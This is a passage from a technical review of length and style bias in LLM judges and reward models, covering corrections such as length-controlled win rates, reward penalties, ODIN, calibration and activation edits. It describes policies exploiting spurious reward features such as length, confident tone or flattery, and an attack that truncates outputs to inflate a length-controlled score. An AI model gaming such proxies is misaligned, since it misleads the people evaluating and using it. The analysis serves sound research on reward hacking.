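| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

(Models can share a rank.)

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further in the ranking than controlling for length alone, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. Part of the reason is that responses with lists tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the formatting terms absorbed some of the effect of length. A feature's influence on the ranking also depends on how consistently models differ in it, so a modest preference for bold type matters more if one model uses bold in every response than if all models use it equally.

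Style control estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient works better for a model that is always verbose, because votes on other models also help to estimate the coefficient. But sharing it means assuming that extra length has the same effect for every model. The website is now called Arena, and its *FAQ* describes style control as part of how the site computes its ratings.

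### A reference length for clinical answers

A benchmark that grades each answer against a rubric has no opposing response to use as a reference for length. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark built on clinicians' real chats with language models, estimates how scores vary with length from responses of varying verbosity. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on that approach for a Chinese-language benchmark with 1,217 open-ended questions.

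They asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to a third of the questions. An automated judge checked every answer against criteria written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The adjusted score of an answer with $L$ characters is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \max\big(0,\; S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\big), \qquad \beta = 0.0000575$$

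The reference length $L_0$ is the median length of the ordinary answers that all ten tested systems gave to questions of the same type. For questions about real laboratory reports, it is 1,730 characters. An answer of that length keeps its original score. A score of 0.40 becomes about 0.34 if the answer has 2,730 characters and about 0.46 if it has 730. An answer with a safety-critical error gets zero whatever its length.

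The adjustment did not change the ranking on the laboratory questions. On the other open-ended questions, which describe short clinical scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same length correction to all ten systems, although they estimate its slope from only two of them. On the scenario questions, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.079 per 1,000 characters and Qwen's by 0.042, with margins of error that barely overlap. They therefore describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

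The formula also gives credit to a blank answer. On a laboratory question, a blank answer meets none of the criteria but is 1,730 characters shorter than the reference, so its adjusted score is about 0.10, unless the judge treats an omission as a safety-critical error. For comparison, the ten systems' unadjusted scores on these questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. Limiting the credit for brevity to a fraction of the points an answer earned would fix this.

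### When length carries content

AlpacaEval's length control, Arena's style control and the clinical adjustment all estimate how a response would have scored at a different length, assuming its quality stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable when the extra words are padding, but if they contain a needed explanation, a shorter response would have been worse, and the control removes credit the longer one deserved.

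Suppose an unbiased judge scores two writers who each need 60 characters to earn a point. One writes 180 characters and earns three points, and the other writes 240 and earns four. If the correction subtracts a point for every 60 extra characters, the second writer loses the fourth point and the two tie.

Length control can also make an unbiased judge's scores favor terse writers. In the earlier exam example, a terse writer and a wordy one earned the same marks but needed 60 and 135 characters per point. A regression with a term for each writer and a shared length term estimates that each extra character is associated with about 0.009 points, because each writer's fuller answers are longer. The wordy writer uses 225 more characters on average, so holding length equal puts the terse writer two points ahead on a four-point question, even though their answers cover the same material. A reader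 might reasonably prefer the terse writer, but a gap of half the available marks is too large.

All three groups acknowledge some version of the problem. Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption. LMSYS notes that an answer that explains its reasoning, for example, may be both longer and better. Zhao and colleagues point out that asking for a detailed answer changes its content as well as its length, so their slope reflects both. This is especially likely with their rubric because the judge gives points for specific medical criteria, and a fuller answer can meet more of them.

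Automated judges can sometimes recognize when length is justified. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete response at least 88 percent of the time. Subtracting credit for length from those verdicts would make them less accurate.

It is hard to tell from leaderboard data how often this happens. The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that AlpacaEval's length control improved its ranking of models overall in early 2024, but it doesn't establish that the control corrected each model by the right amount. A ranking of chatbots on simple English instructions is also weak evidence about medical answers. Randomized experiments would be better evidence, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. Researchers could show people and automated judges the same content at different lengths and measure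 whether the judges gave more credit for length than the people did.

### Formatting, tone and confidence

Even a perfect control for length leaves a judge's other preferences in place. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in markdown with features such as headings and lists, and the other in plain prose. On the same scale as before, their bias toward markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored formatted responses even though it had slightly preferred shorter ones in the length test.

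Markdown can make a response easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. In a small human sample, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the automated judges chose it much more often on the same pairs, between 73 and 97 percent of the time.

A regression can also control for formatting, as Arena's does, but only after someone has identified the feature and measured it. In a later post, Arena noted that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and it added terms for emoji and tone. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each response on a five-step scale. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. When the regression controlled for length, formatting, tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The objection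 to controlling for length also applies to tone, since a cheerful response may also be more helpful.

Confidence is another feature that style controls might cover. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, list it with length and formatting among the superficial features that reward models can favor. They tested five reward models on pairs of Arena responses in which style favored one response and the human vote favored the other. Four models agreed with the human vote on less than half of the pairs, and the lowest agreed on 20 percent. Because every pair had this conflict, the test exaggerates how often these models are wrong on ordinary responses. Arena's published style terms don't measure confidence, so a confident tone could still raise a model's controlled rating if voters like it.

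### Choosing models by the controlled score

Researchers soon began using the length-controlled score to decide which training methods work. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines improvements from several preference-optimization methods, uses it for evaluation. The score's 0.98 correlation with human rankings came from models built before length-controlled AlpacaEval existed, so nobody could have chosen them for doing well on it. Once people select models by the score, that correlation is no longer enough to show that the score works.

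Dubois and colleagues tested an attack in which they cut GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes nearly all of the losses to short length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. The altered responses had an ordinary win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9 percent, about the same as Claude 2.1's with complete responses.

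To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added the penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model itself. Even with the penalty, the attack's nearly empty outputs scored 12.2 percent, about twice the 5.9 percent that the small model Alpaca 7B got with complete responses.

Selection can distort the score even if nobody intends an attack. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest win rate. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 1.8 points, so the best of the ten would look up to 2.7 points better than it is, on average. Using more instructions would reduce this error but not the judge's preference for markdown. If the versions differ in how much formatting they use, selection will also tend to favor the most heavily formatted one.

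Evidence that this has happened on a large scale is limited. Arena noticed the more expressive models after it introduced style control, which would fit a shift from length and formatting to tone. But voters could see and reward an expressive tone all along, so developers might have moved toward it without any length control. More broadly, *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that judges' preferences, which researchers often use to claim that a new preference-optimization method works, do not correlate with more concrete measures of progress. This finding is about automated judges in general, so it doesn't show whether length control makes the problem better or worse.

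Selection by automated score is also becoming easier. Arena's AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to vote on a new model's responses and produce a rating in less than an hour. Arena tested it on models released after April 2026, when the training data ended. The automated and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and when two models were more than 10 rating points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 percent of the time.

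Arena recommends AutoEval for shortlisting models before a full human evaluation. It doesn't report how much the reward model relies on length, or how accurate the ratings remain when a developer uses them to choose among many versions of the same model. Such versions may be only a few points apart, too close to tell apart even with human votes. Arena updates the automated rating once enough people have voted, which could reveal that a released model's score was too high, but not that a discarded version was better.

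## Length penalties and other corrections to the scorer

Length-controlled metrics correct a comparison after a judge has made it. They don't change the reward model, so the responses of a policy trained with it can still get longer. To prevent this, developers have to change how the scorer weighs its features, what data it learns from, or the score that training uses.

### Reweighting an essay engine

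One way to correct an essay engine is to remove length from each feature before adding the features up. Dividing counts by the number of words, as e-rater 2.0 did, removes only part of it. A stricter method would predict each feature $f$ from the word count $W$ and keep what the prediction misses:

$$f_{\text{adj}} = f - (a + bW)$$

On the essays used for the fit, the adjusted features have no correlation with word count, and neither does any weighted sum of them. But this would cost the engine much of its agreement with human raters. In ETS's 2004 data, length correlated with human scores at 0.78. A score that has no correlation with length can then correlate with the human scores at no more than

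$$\sqrt{1 - 0.78^2} \approx 0.63$$

even if it captures everything else perfectly. Testing organizations commonly require 0.70, so the engine would fail the usual test whether the raters' preference for length was justified or not.

Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, tested a milder change, a version of e-rater that weights every feature equally. A hypothetical engine shows how equal weights can reduce the correlation between score and length. It has ten standardized features that don't correlate with one another, two of which correlate with length at 0.5 and eight at 0.1. If the first two have 40 percent of the weight, as organization and development did in ETS's 2004 regression, the total score correlates with length at 0.74. With equal weights, those two have only 20 percent, and the correlation falls to 0.57.

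Attali found that the equal-weights score had a significantly lower correlation with essay length and the same high reliability. The unchanged reliability is the more surprising result, because word count had been e-rater's most consistent feature from one essay to the next, and reducing its influence might have made the scores less consistent. Both versions also reproduced the differences in human scores between countries and between essay prompts.

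A reliable score can still be inaccurate. Regression weights are chosen to best fit the human scores in the training essays, so equal weights fit those scores no better and may fit them worse. If the raters give too much credit for length, some of the lost agreement is an improvement, but agreement statistics can't show how much.

### Changing the preference data

Developers can correct a reward model by changing the pairs it learns from. Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs at random until, for example, the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it was 20 tokens shorter.

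They also tried training on only about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. Separately, they tried adding mismatched pairs, in which a rejected response to the right prompt counts as better than a preferred response to some other prompt. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between reward and length for responses to the same prompt.

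| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's preference for length and nearly everything else it had learned, since its accuracy of 52.6 percent is barely better than guessing. A model that ignores length should lose some accuracy if the test pairs still favor the longer response. On Stack, the balanced reward model had almost no length correlation and was still well above chance, so it must have learned other features. The slightly negative correlations on both datasets follow from the earlier algebra if longer responses really are somewhat better.

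Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. The preferred responses in those machine-written pairs probably contain features, such as offers of further detail, that correlate with length even when the pairs are balanced.

A policy trained on the balanced Stack model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 under standard PPO and 203 before training. The simulated annotators preferred its responses to those of standard PPO 57 percent of the time. Since these annotators tend to favor length, their preference for much shorter responses is good evidence that the responses improved. On RLCD, however, the same method produced responses averaging 82 tokens, with a win rate of only 44 percent. There is no PPO result for the balanced WebGPT model, which would have given a policy little to learn from.

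Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that didn't reduce accuracy on any dataset. Singhal and colleagues didn't design it to target length, but it probably does so indirectly. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so the off-topic response, which loses, will be the longer of the two slightly more often. On WebGPT, the resulting policy matched standard PPO (49 percent) with 139 tokens instead of 230. On RLCD, it wrote more than standard PPO did (112 tokens compared with 94), even though its reward model had a lower length correlation.

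### The linear penalty

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \alpha\, L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, and the penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens.

| | Reward | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
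| 200-token answer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 350-token answer | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The reward model gives 4 points for the extra 150 tokens, and the length penalty subtracts 6, so the shorter response scores higher. It should if the extra tokens only repeat the answer in other words, but not if they warn people who take blood thinners to ask a doctor first. The penalty is the same in both cases, so lowering it below about 2.7 points per 100 tokens would make the longer response score higher whether the extra tokens are a warning or repetition.

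There is a price at which the adjusted reward no longer correlates with length:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are their standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues used a different price. They added $(1 - L/N)\,\sigma_r$ to the reward, where $N$ is a length they didn't want responses to exceed, so each token costs $\sigma_r/N$. If $N$ is 200 tokens and lengths have a standard deviation of 50, this lowers a correlation of 0.72 only to 0.56. A policy trained on the adjusted reward would still tend to get longer.

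The penalty worked in only one of the researchers' three settings. On WebGPT and Stack, PPO failed to converge, meaning the reward didn't rise during training. On RLCD, the policy wrote 72 tokens on average, compared with 94 under standard PPO and 59 before training. It won 44 percent of comparisons with standard PPO, though the judge's preference for length may partly explain that loss. The researchers take the failures to converge as further evidence that PPO had relied mainly on length, but a poorly chosen penalty size could also make training fail.

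Other changes to PPO shortened responses on WebGPT with a smaller drop in win rate. Rescaling the rewards by their recent mean and standard deviation gave responses of 128 tokens and a win rate of 49 percent against standard PPO. Replacing overlong responses with others from the same batch gave 127 tokens and 48 percent. Tripling the KL penalty gave 120 tokens but only 45 percent. No change returned responses to their original length of 100 tokens, and on the other two datasets the changes either lowered the win rate or failed to converge.

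In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the right penalty coefficient $\alpha$ changes during training, because the covariance between reward and length changes as the policy does. They kept $\alpha$ constant within a run and treated it as a setting to tune. To allow for the judge's length bias, they trained many policies with different settings and compared the best win scores at each response length. The length penalty raised the best scores, but not as much as changing the reward model itself. A stronger KL penalty kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting point and gave a worse win score.

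### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Chen and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The model has to predict the labelers' choices from the sum of the two. Training also minimizes

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of responses. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero, and the second pushes the length head's toward 1. The length head can then account for labelers' choices that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to. Before training a policy, the developers discard the length head.

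Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the policies. The method assumes that quality and length should be uncorrelated. If better responses to some kinds of prompt are usually longer, forcing the correlation to zero removes credit they deserve.

ODIN's correlation term also measures only a linear relationship. Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve flattens at about 100 tokens, so a linear penalty that suits short responses would penalize long ones too much. They instead train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the bias shrinks.

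They compared this method with the linear penalty and ODIN on Anthropic's dialogue data, using reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | Qwen, longer preferred | Qwen, shorter preferred | Gemma, longer preferred | Gemma, shorter preferred |
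| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Bias fitting comes closest to equal accuracy on both kinds of pairs. Overall accuracy hardly changes (from 70.1 to 69.8 percent with Qwen, and from 66.4 to 67.3 percent with Gemma) because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other. Developers who looked only at overall accuracy would have almost no reason to prefer any of these reward models, even though the models behave quite differently.

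Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own method, and the penalty and ODIN might have done better with more tuning. They acknowledge that the correct correlation between human preference and length may not be zero, since people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Training a new reward model is expensive, so several groups have tried to correct an existing one. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They take a large set of scored responses, estimate the average reward $\hat r(L)$ at each length, and subtract it:

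$$r_{\text{cal}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \hat r(L(y))$$

Huang and colleagues estimate the average reward at a given length by fitting a line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the nearest ones the most weight. In the ibuprofen example, suppose that responses of about 200 tokens have an average reward of 7 and those of about 350 tokens an average of 10. The calibrated rewards are then 3 and 4, so the longer answer wins. The extra tokens lead to a deduction of 3 points instead of 6, because the deduction is now estimated from the data. But it still doesn't depend on what those tokens contain, and it is right on average only if responses of different lengths are equally good on average, as they assume.

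Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for models with a stronger length bias.

A later study, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a serious side effect of calibration. On the "hard" part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style, calibration raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 50 to 80 percent. On the "easy" part, where the better response has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 71 percent, but the model now preferred plain responses to elaborate ones.

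Calibration also pools responses to all prompts, which Fein and colleagues identify as another problem. On AlpacaEval prompts, it lowered the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the average size was 0.10 before calibration and 0.12 after. Selecting the best of several responses and choosing pairs for DPO both depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

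On grade-school math problems, calibration made most reward models favor longer solutions to the same problem, probably because harder problems get solutions that are longer and more often wrong. Rewards in the pooled data then fall with length, and calibration compensates by adding reward for length.

Fein and colleagues' own method acts on the reward model's internal activations. They average the final-layer activations for verbose solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to get a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$ of every response:

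$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In a test with lengthened math solutions, the correction countered bias both for and against length. The AllenAI model chose the long correct solution over a wrong one 75.5 percent of the time, up from 56.2. DeBERTa's rate fell from 83.7 percent to 46.6, close to chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

A length direction found in one kind of text may not work for another. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues made new directions from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. Those responses can differ in content as well as length, so removing the direction may also remove some useful information.

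Liu and colleagues edit the reward model's final weights in BIASREDUCER. This is closely related to removing a direction from the activations. If the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, then

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

so taking $p$ out of the activations gives the same reward as taking it out of the weights. BIASREDUCER adds a strength $\lambda$:

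$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

where $C$ is the direction in which the activations vary with a learned measure of some attribute, such as length or confidence. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a fixed limit. For a new set of responses, the method then picks the attributes that most affect the rewards and applies those edits, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

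Combining several edits raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The 18.0-point gain was on the style-conflict pairs from Arena described earlier, so it overstates the benefit on ordinary responses.

The 2026 study that tested calibration on RM-Bench proposes a different intervention. The method finds the neurons whose activations most closely track length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or word overlap with the prompt, then replaces those activations with their median values. Fewer than 2 percent of neurons need this change. The method avoided calibration's large losses on stylish responses but did much less to correct the bias. For FsfairX, accuracy on pairs in which the better response was shorter rose only from 77.9 to 78.0 percent, compared with 86.0 for calibration and 85.1 for a linear penalty.

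### Building the correction into DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, but the same idea carries over. Park and colleagues added a length term to its objective. If one subtracts $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeats the derivation of DPO, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) \right)$$

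With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside the parentheses. Before any training, the formula therefore gives it a 62 percent chance of being preferred, because length explains part of the choice. The pair gets a weight of 0.38 in the first update instead of 0.5, while a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62, so pairs in which the shorter response won have more influence on training. As with any linear penalty, $\alpha$ has to be tuned, and the adjustment for a longer response is the same whatever the extra text contains.

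*SimPO* (2024) divides by length instead. Its implicit reward is the average log probability per token, with no reference model:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, SimPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and also requires the preferred response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

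Dividing by length matters because a sum of log probabilities falls with every extra token. Suppose each token has a log probability of −1. A 100-token response then totals −100 and a 50-token response totals −50, although both average −1. If people preferred the longer response, training on totals would have to close a gap of 50 before that response ranked first. Pairs in which people preferred the shorter response would already be in the right order and contribute little to the loss, so training would mostly make long responses more likely.

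The experiments in *SimPO* fit this account. Removing the division by length hurt results more than removing any other part of the method. The reward then had a strong positive correlation with length, and the model ranked pairs incorrectly when the preferred response was shorter. With the division, the model gave the preferred response a higher reward on average, whatever the difference in length.

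Dividing by length caused a problem in GRPO because longer wrong answers received a smaller penalty per token. SimPO also spreads the penalty on a long rejected response over more tokens, but it trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't reduce the penalty by writing more.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the likelihood of a response, so that a preference for verbosity has less influence on training. It reports better performance than existing methods, with responses 10 to 40 percent shorter.

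### Comparing the results

The table gives results before and after each correction where the studies report both. For Singhal and colleagues, "before" means standard PPO, which is also the baseline for the win rate. "LC" means the length-controlled win rate, and "ordinary" means the uncorrected one.

| What the correction changes | Tested by | Length | Accuracy or win rate | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
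| Essay feature weights | Attali | Lower correlation with score | Same reliability | None |
| Training pairs, balanced (Stack) | Singhal and colleagues | 257 → 148 tokens | 57% | Simulated annotators |
| Training pairs, balanced (RLCD) | Singhal and colleagues | 94 → 82 tokens | 44% | Simulated annotators |
| Reward, linear penalty (RLCD) | Singhal and colleagues | 94 → 72 tokens | 44% | Simulated annotators |
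| Reward model, two heads | Zhao and colleagues | 254 → 244 tokens | LC 58.6 → 58.9%; ordinary 61.7 → 63.2% | GPT-4 |
| Reward model, bias fitting | Zhao and colleagues | 254 → 174 tokens | LC 58.6 → 62.2%; ordinary 61.7 → 67.3% | GPT-4 |
| Reward, linear penalty | *Debiasing Reward Models* | 2,193 → 1,571 characters | LC 37.5 → 44.5%; ordinary 47.5 → 40.2% | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Reward, local regression | *Debiasing Reward Models* | 2,193 → 2,119 characters | LC 37.5 → 39.8%; ordinary 47.5 → 47.6% | GPT-4 Turbo |
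| Selected neurons | *Debiasing Reward Models* | 2,193 → 2,201 characters | LC 37.5 → 41.9%; ordinary 47.5 → 50.1% | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Activations, one direction removed | Fein and colleagues | Same-prompt correlation on math 0.08 → 0.01 | Math accuracy 62.1 → 62.8% | Known answers |
| Final weights | Liu and colleagues | 331 → 285 words | Quality 4.29 → 4.53 out of 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

(The rows from Zhao and colleagues are for DPO with Qwen2.5 7B. Those from *Debiasing Reward Models* are for DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with pairs labeled by a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The last row is for GRPO with Qwen3 4B.)

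Effect sizes aren't comparable across studies because the starting models, opponents and judges differ. Even within one study, which correction looks best can depend on the metric. With the 2-billion-parameter reward model, the linear penalty gained 7 points on the length-controlled win rate and lost 7 on the ordinary one, making it the best of the three corrections by the first measure and the worst by the second. Neither measure establishes which correction is best, because GPT-4 Turbo favors length and the length-controlled score can favor terse writers.

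The bias-fitting result is more convincing because both win rates rose while responses got a third shorter. With Gemma 2 9B, responses were also much shorter, but both gains were only about 2 points. BIASREDUCER's result also doesn't depend on length control, but with a second policy, Llama 3.2 3B, quality did not improve (4.02 before the edit and 4.01 after). Its responses fell from 318 words to 291. The shorter responses may not be due to the length edit alone, because the method can edit several attributes at once.

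Fein and colleagues' math test used problems with known answers, which avoids the problem of biased judges. For each problem, each reward model chose the solution it scored highest out of 64. Nearly all of the small average gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The accuracy of the four newer reward models changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Models whose scores already had little correlation with length on ordinary math solutions chose almost the same solutions after the remaining correlation was removed.

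Most of these corrections apply the same rule to every prompt. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2025 method, ALBM, that analyzes the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. Such a method could allow longer answers to prompts that need detail, but the prompt alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular long answer is useful or padded.

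## Whether removing length from the score fixes the proxy problem

Correcting a reward model for length is worthwhile only if a policy trained on the corrected reward gives better answers than one trained on the original. Shorter responses and a lower correlation between reward and length don't show that the answers are better. Length is only one of several features that tend to accompany quality, so after it is removed from the score, a policy can still raise its reward through the others, for instance by sounding more certain than it should.

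*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this outcome. The paper proves that common tests can't detect it, and reports an experiment in which a length penalty made a policy less accurate. It also tests the correction that removes a length direction from a reward model's activations, which Lamparth and Fein helped devise.

### Five outcomes of a correction

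Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point and KL penalty, one optimal for the original reward and the other for the corrected reward. They ask whether the correction raises true quality, and whether it changes the average of any spurious feature besides the one it targets. They call a feature spurious if it adds no information about true quality once the prompt and the response's other features are known.

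| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

If a length penalty makes responses shorter and more accurate but also more flattering, it has only partly succeeded. The flattery is easy to miss because the responses have improved overall.

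A length penalty can overcorrect because it is too strong or because length was partly measuring something useful. If answers to a question are best at 150 tokens and the uncorrected policy writes 250, a penalty that cuts them to 60 is too strong, and a weaker one would have helped. But if the penalty removes warnings and reasons, it does harm at any strength. Developers can distinguish the two cases by repeating the training with several weaker penalties. If any of the resulting policies beats the uncorrected one, the original penalty was too strong.

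These definitions count a change in either direction. If shorter responses also became less flattering, the result would count as contaminated, even though most people would welcome the change.

### Why a fixed set of texts can't separate the outcomes

Developers usually test a reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of texts such as the response pairs in RewardBench 2. During training, the model scores whatever the policy writes. Features that are unrelated in the audit texts may be closely related in the policy's responses.

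A simplified version of the proof shows why this matters. Take a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, where only accuracy contributes to true quality. The correction removes length. In the starting policy's responses, each feature has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the optimal-policy formula, rewarding length raises average length by $1/\beta$, and it also moves every feature that correlates with length. Removing the reward for length undoes both effects, so the average of any other feature $j$ changes by

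$$\Delta_j = -\frac{r_{\text{length},\,j}}{\beta}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the starting policy's responses. The table applies this to five starting policies with $\beta$ at 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
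| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Removing length from the score does harm when the starting policy's longer responses are less confident and more accurate. The reward for length had lowered confidence and raised accuracy, so removing it makes responses more confident and less accurate.

An audit gives identical results in all five cases because the texts, the reward model and the correction are the same. Only the starting policy differs, which the audit doesn't cover. Adding more audit texts or knowing the true quality of each one wouldn't distinguish the cases. Neither would checking that the trained policy writes less, since average length falls by exactly one standard deviation in every row.

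(The published proof uses a positive correlation between the two spurious features. In its substitution case, the policy therefore ends up exploiting the second feature less than before, which counts only because the definition ignores direction. The proof works equally well with the negative correlation used here.)

The theorem shows that an audit can't certify a correction, but it doesn't show that audits are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and others in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 with how well they worked for PPO. An audit can also miss an improvement. In an experiment by Lingfeng Shen and others, retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by at most one percentage point, but human raters found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8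 percent to 50.9.

The proof also assumes that the audit texts don't come from the starting policy. If they do, developers can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting policy almost never wrote, which often happens when the trained policy exploits length.

### Scale and the choice of audit texts

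Tests that only check which response ranks higher also miss changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Correcting for length changes the scale too. If the three features in the example are uncorrelated in the audit texts, removing length cuts the standard deviation of the reward from $\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{2}$. Training on the corrected reward is then equivalent to restoring its original standard deviation and making the KL penalty 22 percent stronger. Some of the apparent benefit of removing length may therefore come from weaker optimization.

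The choice of audit texts can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curves with length, so its slope depends on how long the texts are. They used the same reward model and starting policy with different audit texts. With audit texts of average length, the estimated effect of length was +1.0, and subtracting it lowered true quality by 0.10. With much shorter audit texts, the estimate was −1.4, so subtracting it added reward for length, and true quality rose by 0.14. Real reward models may have this problem too, since the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted was steep for short responses and nearly flat for long ones.

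### A test that could certify a correction

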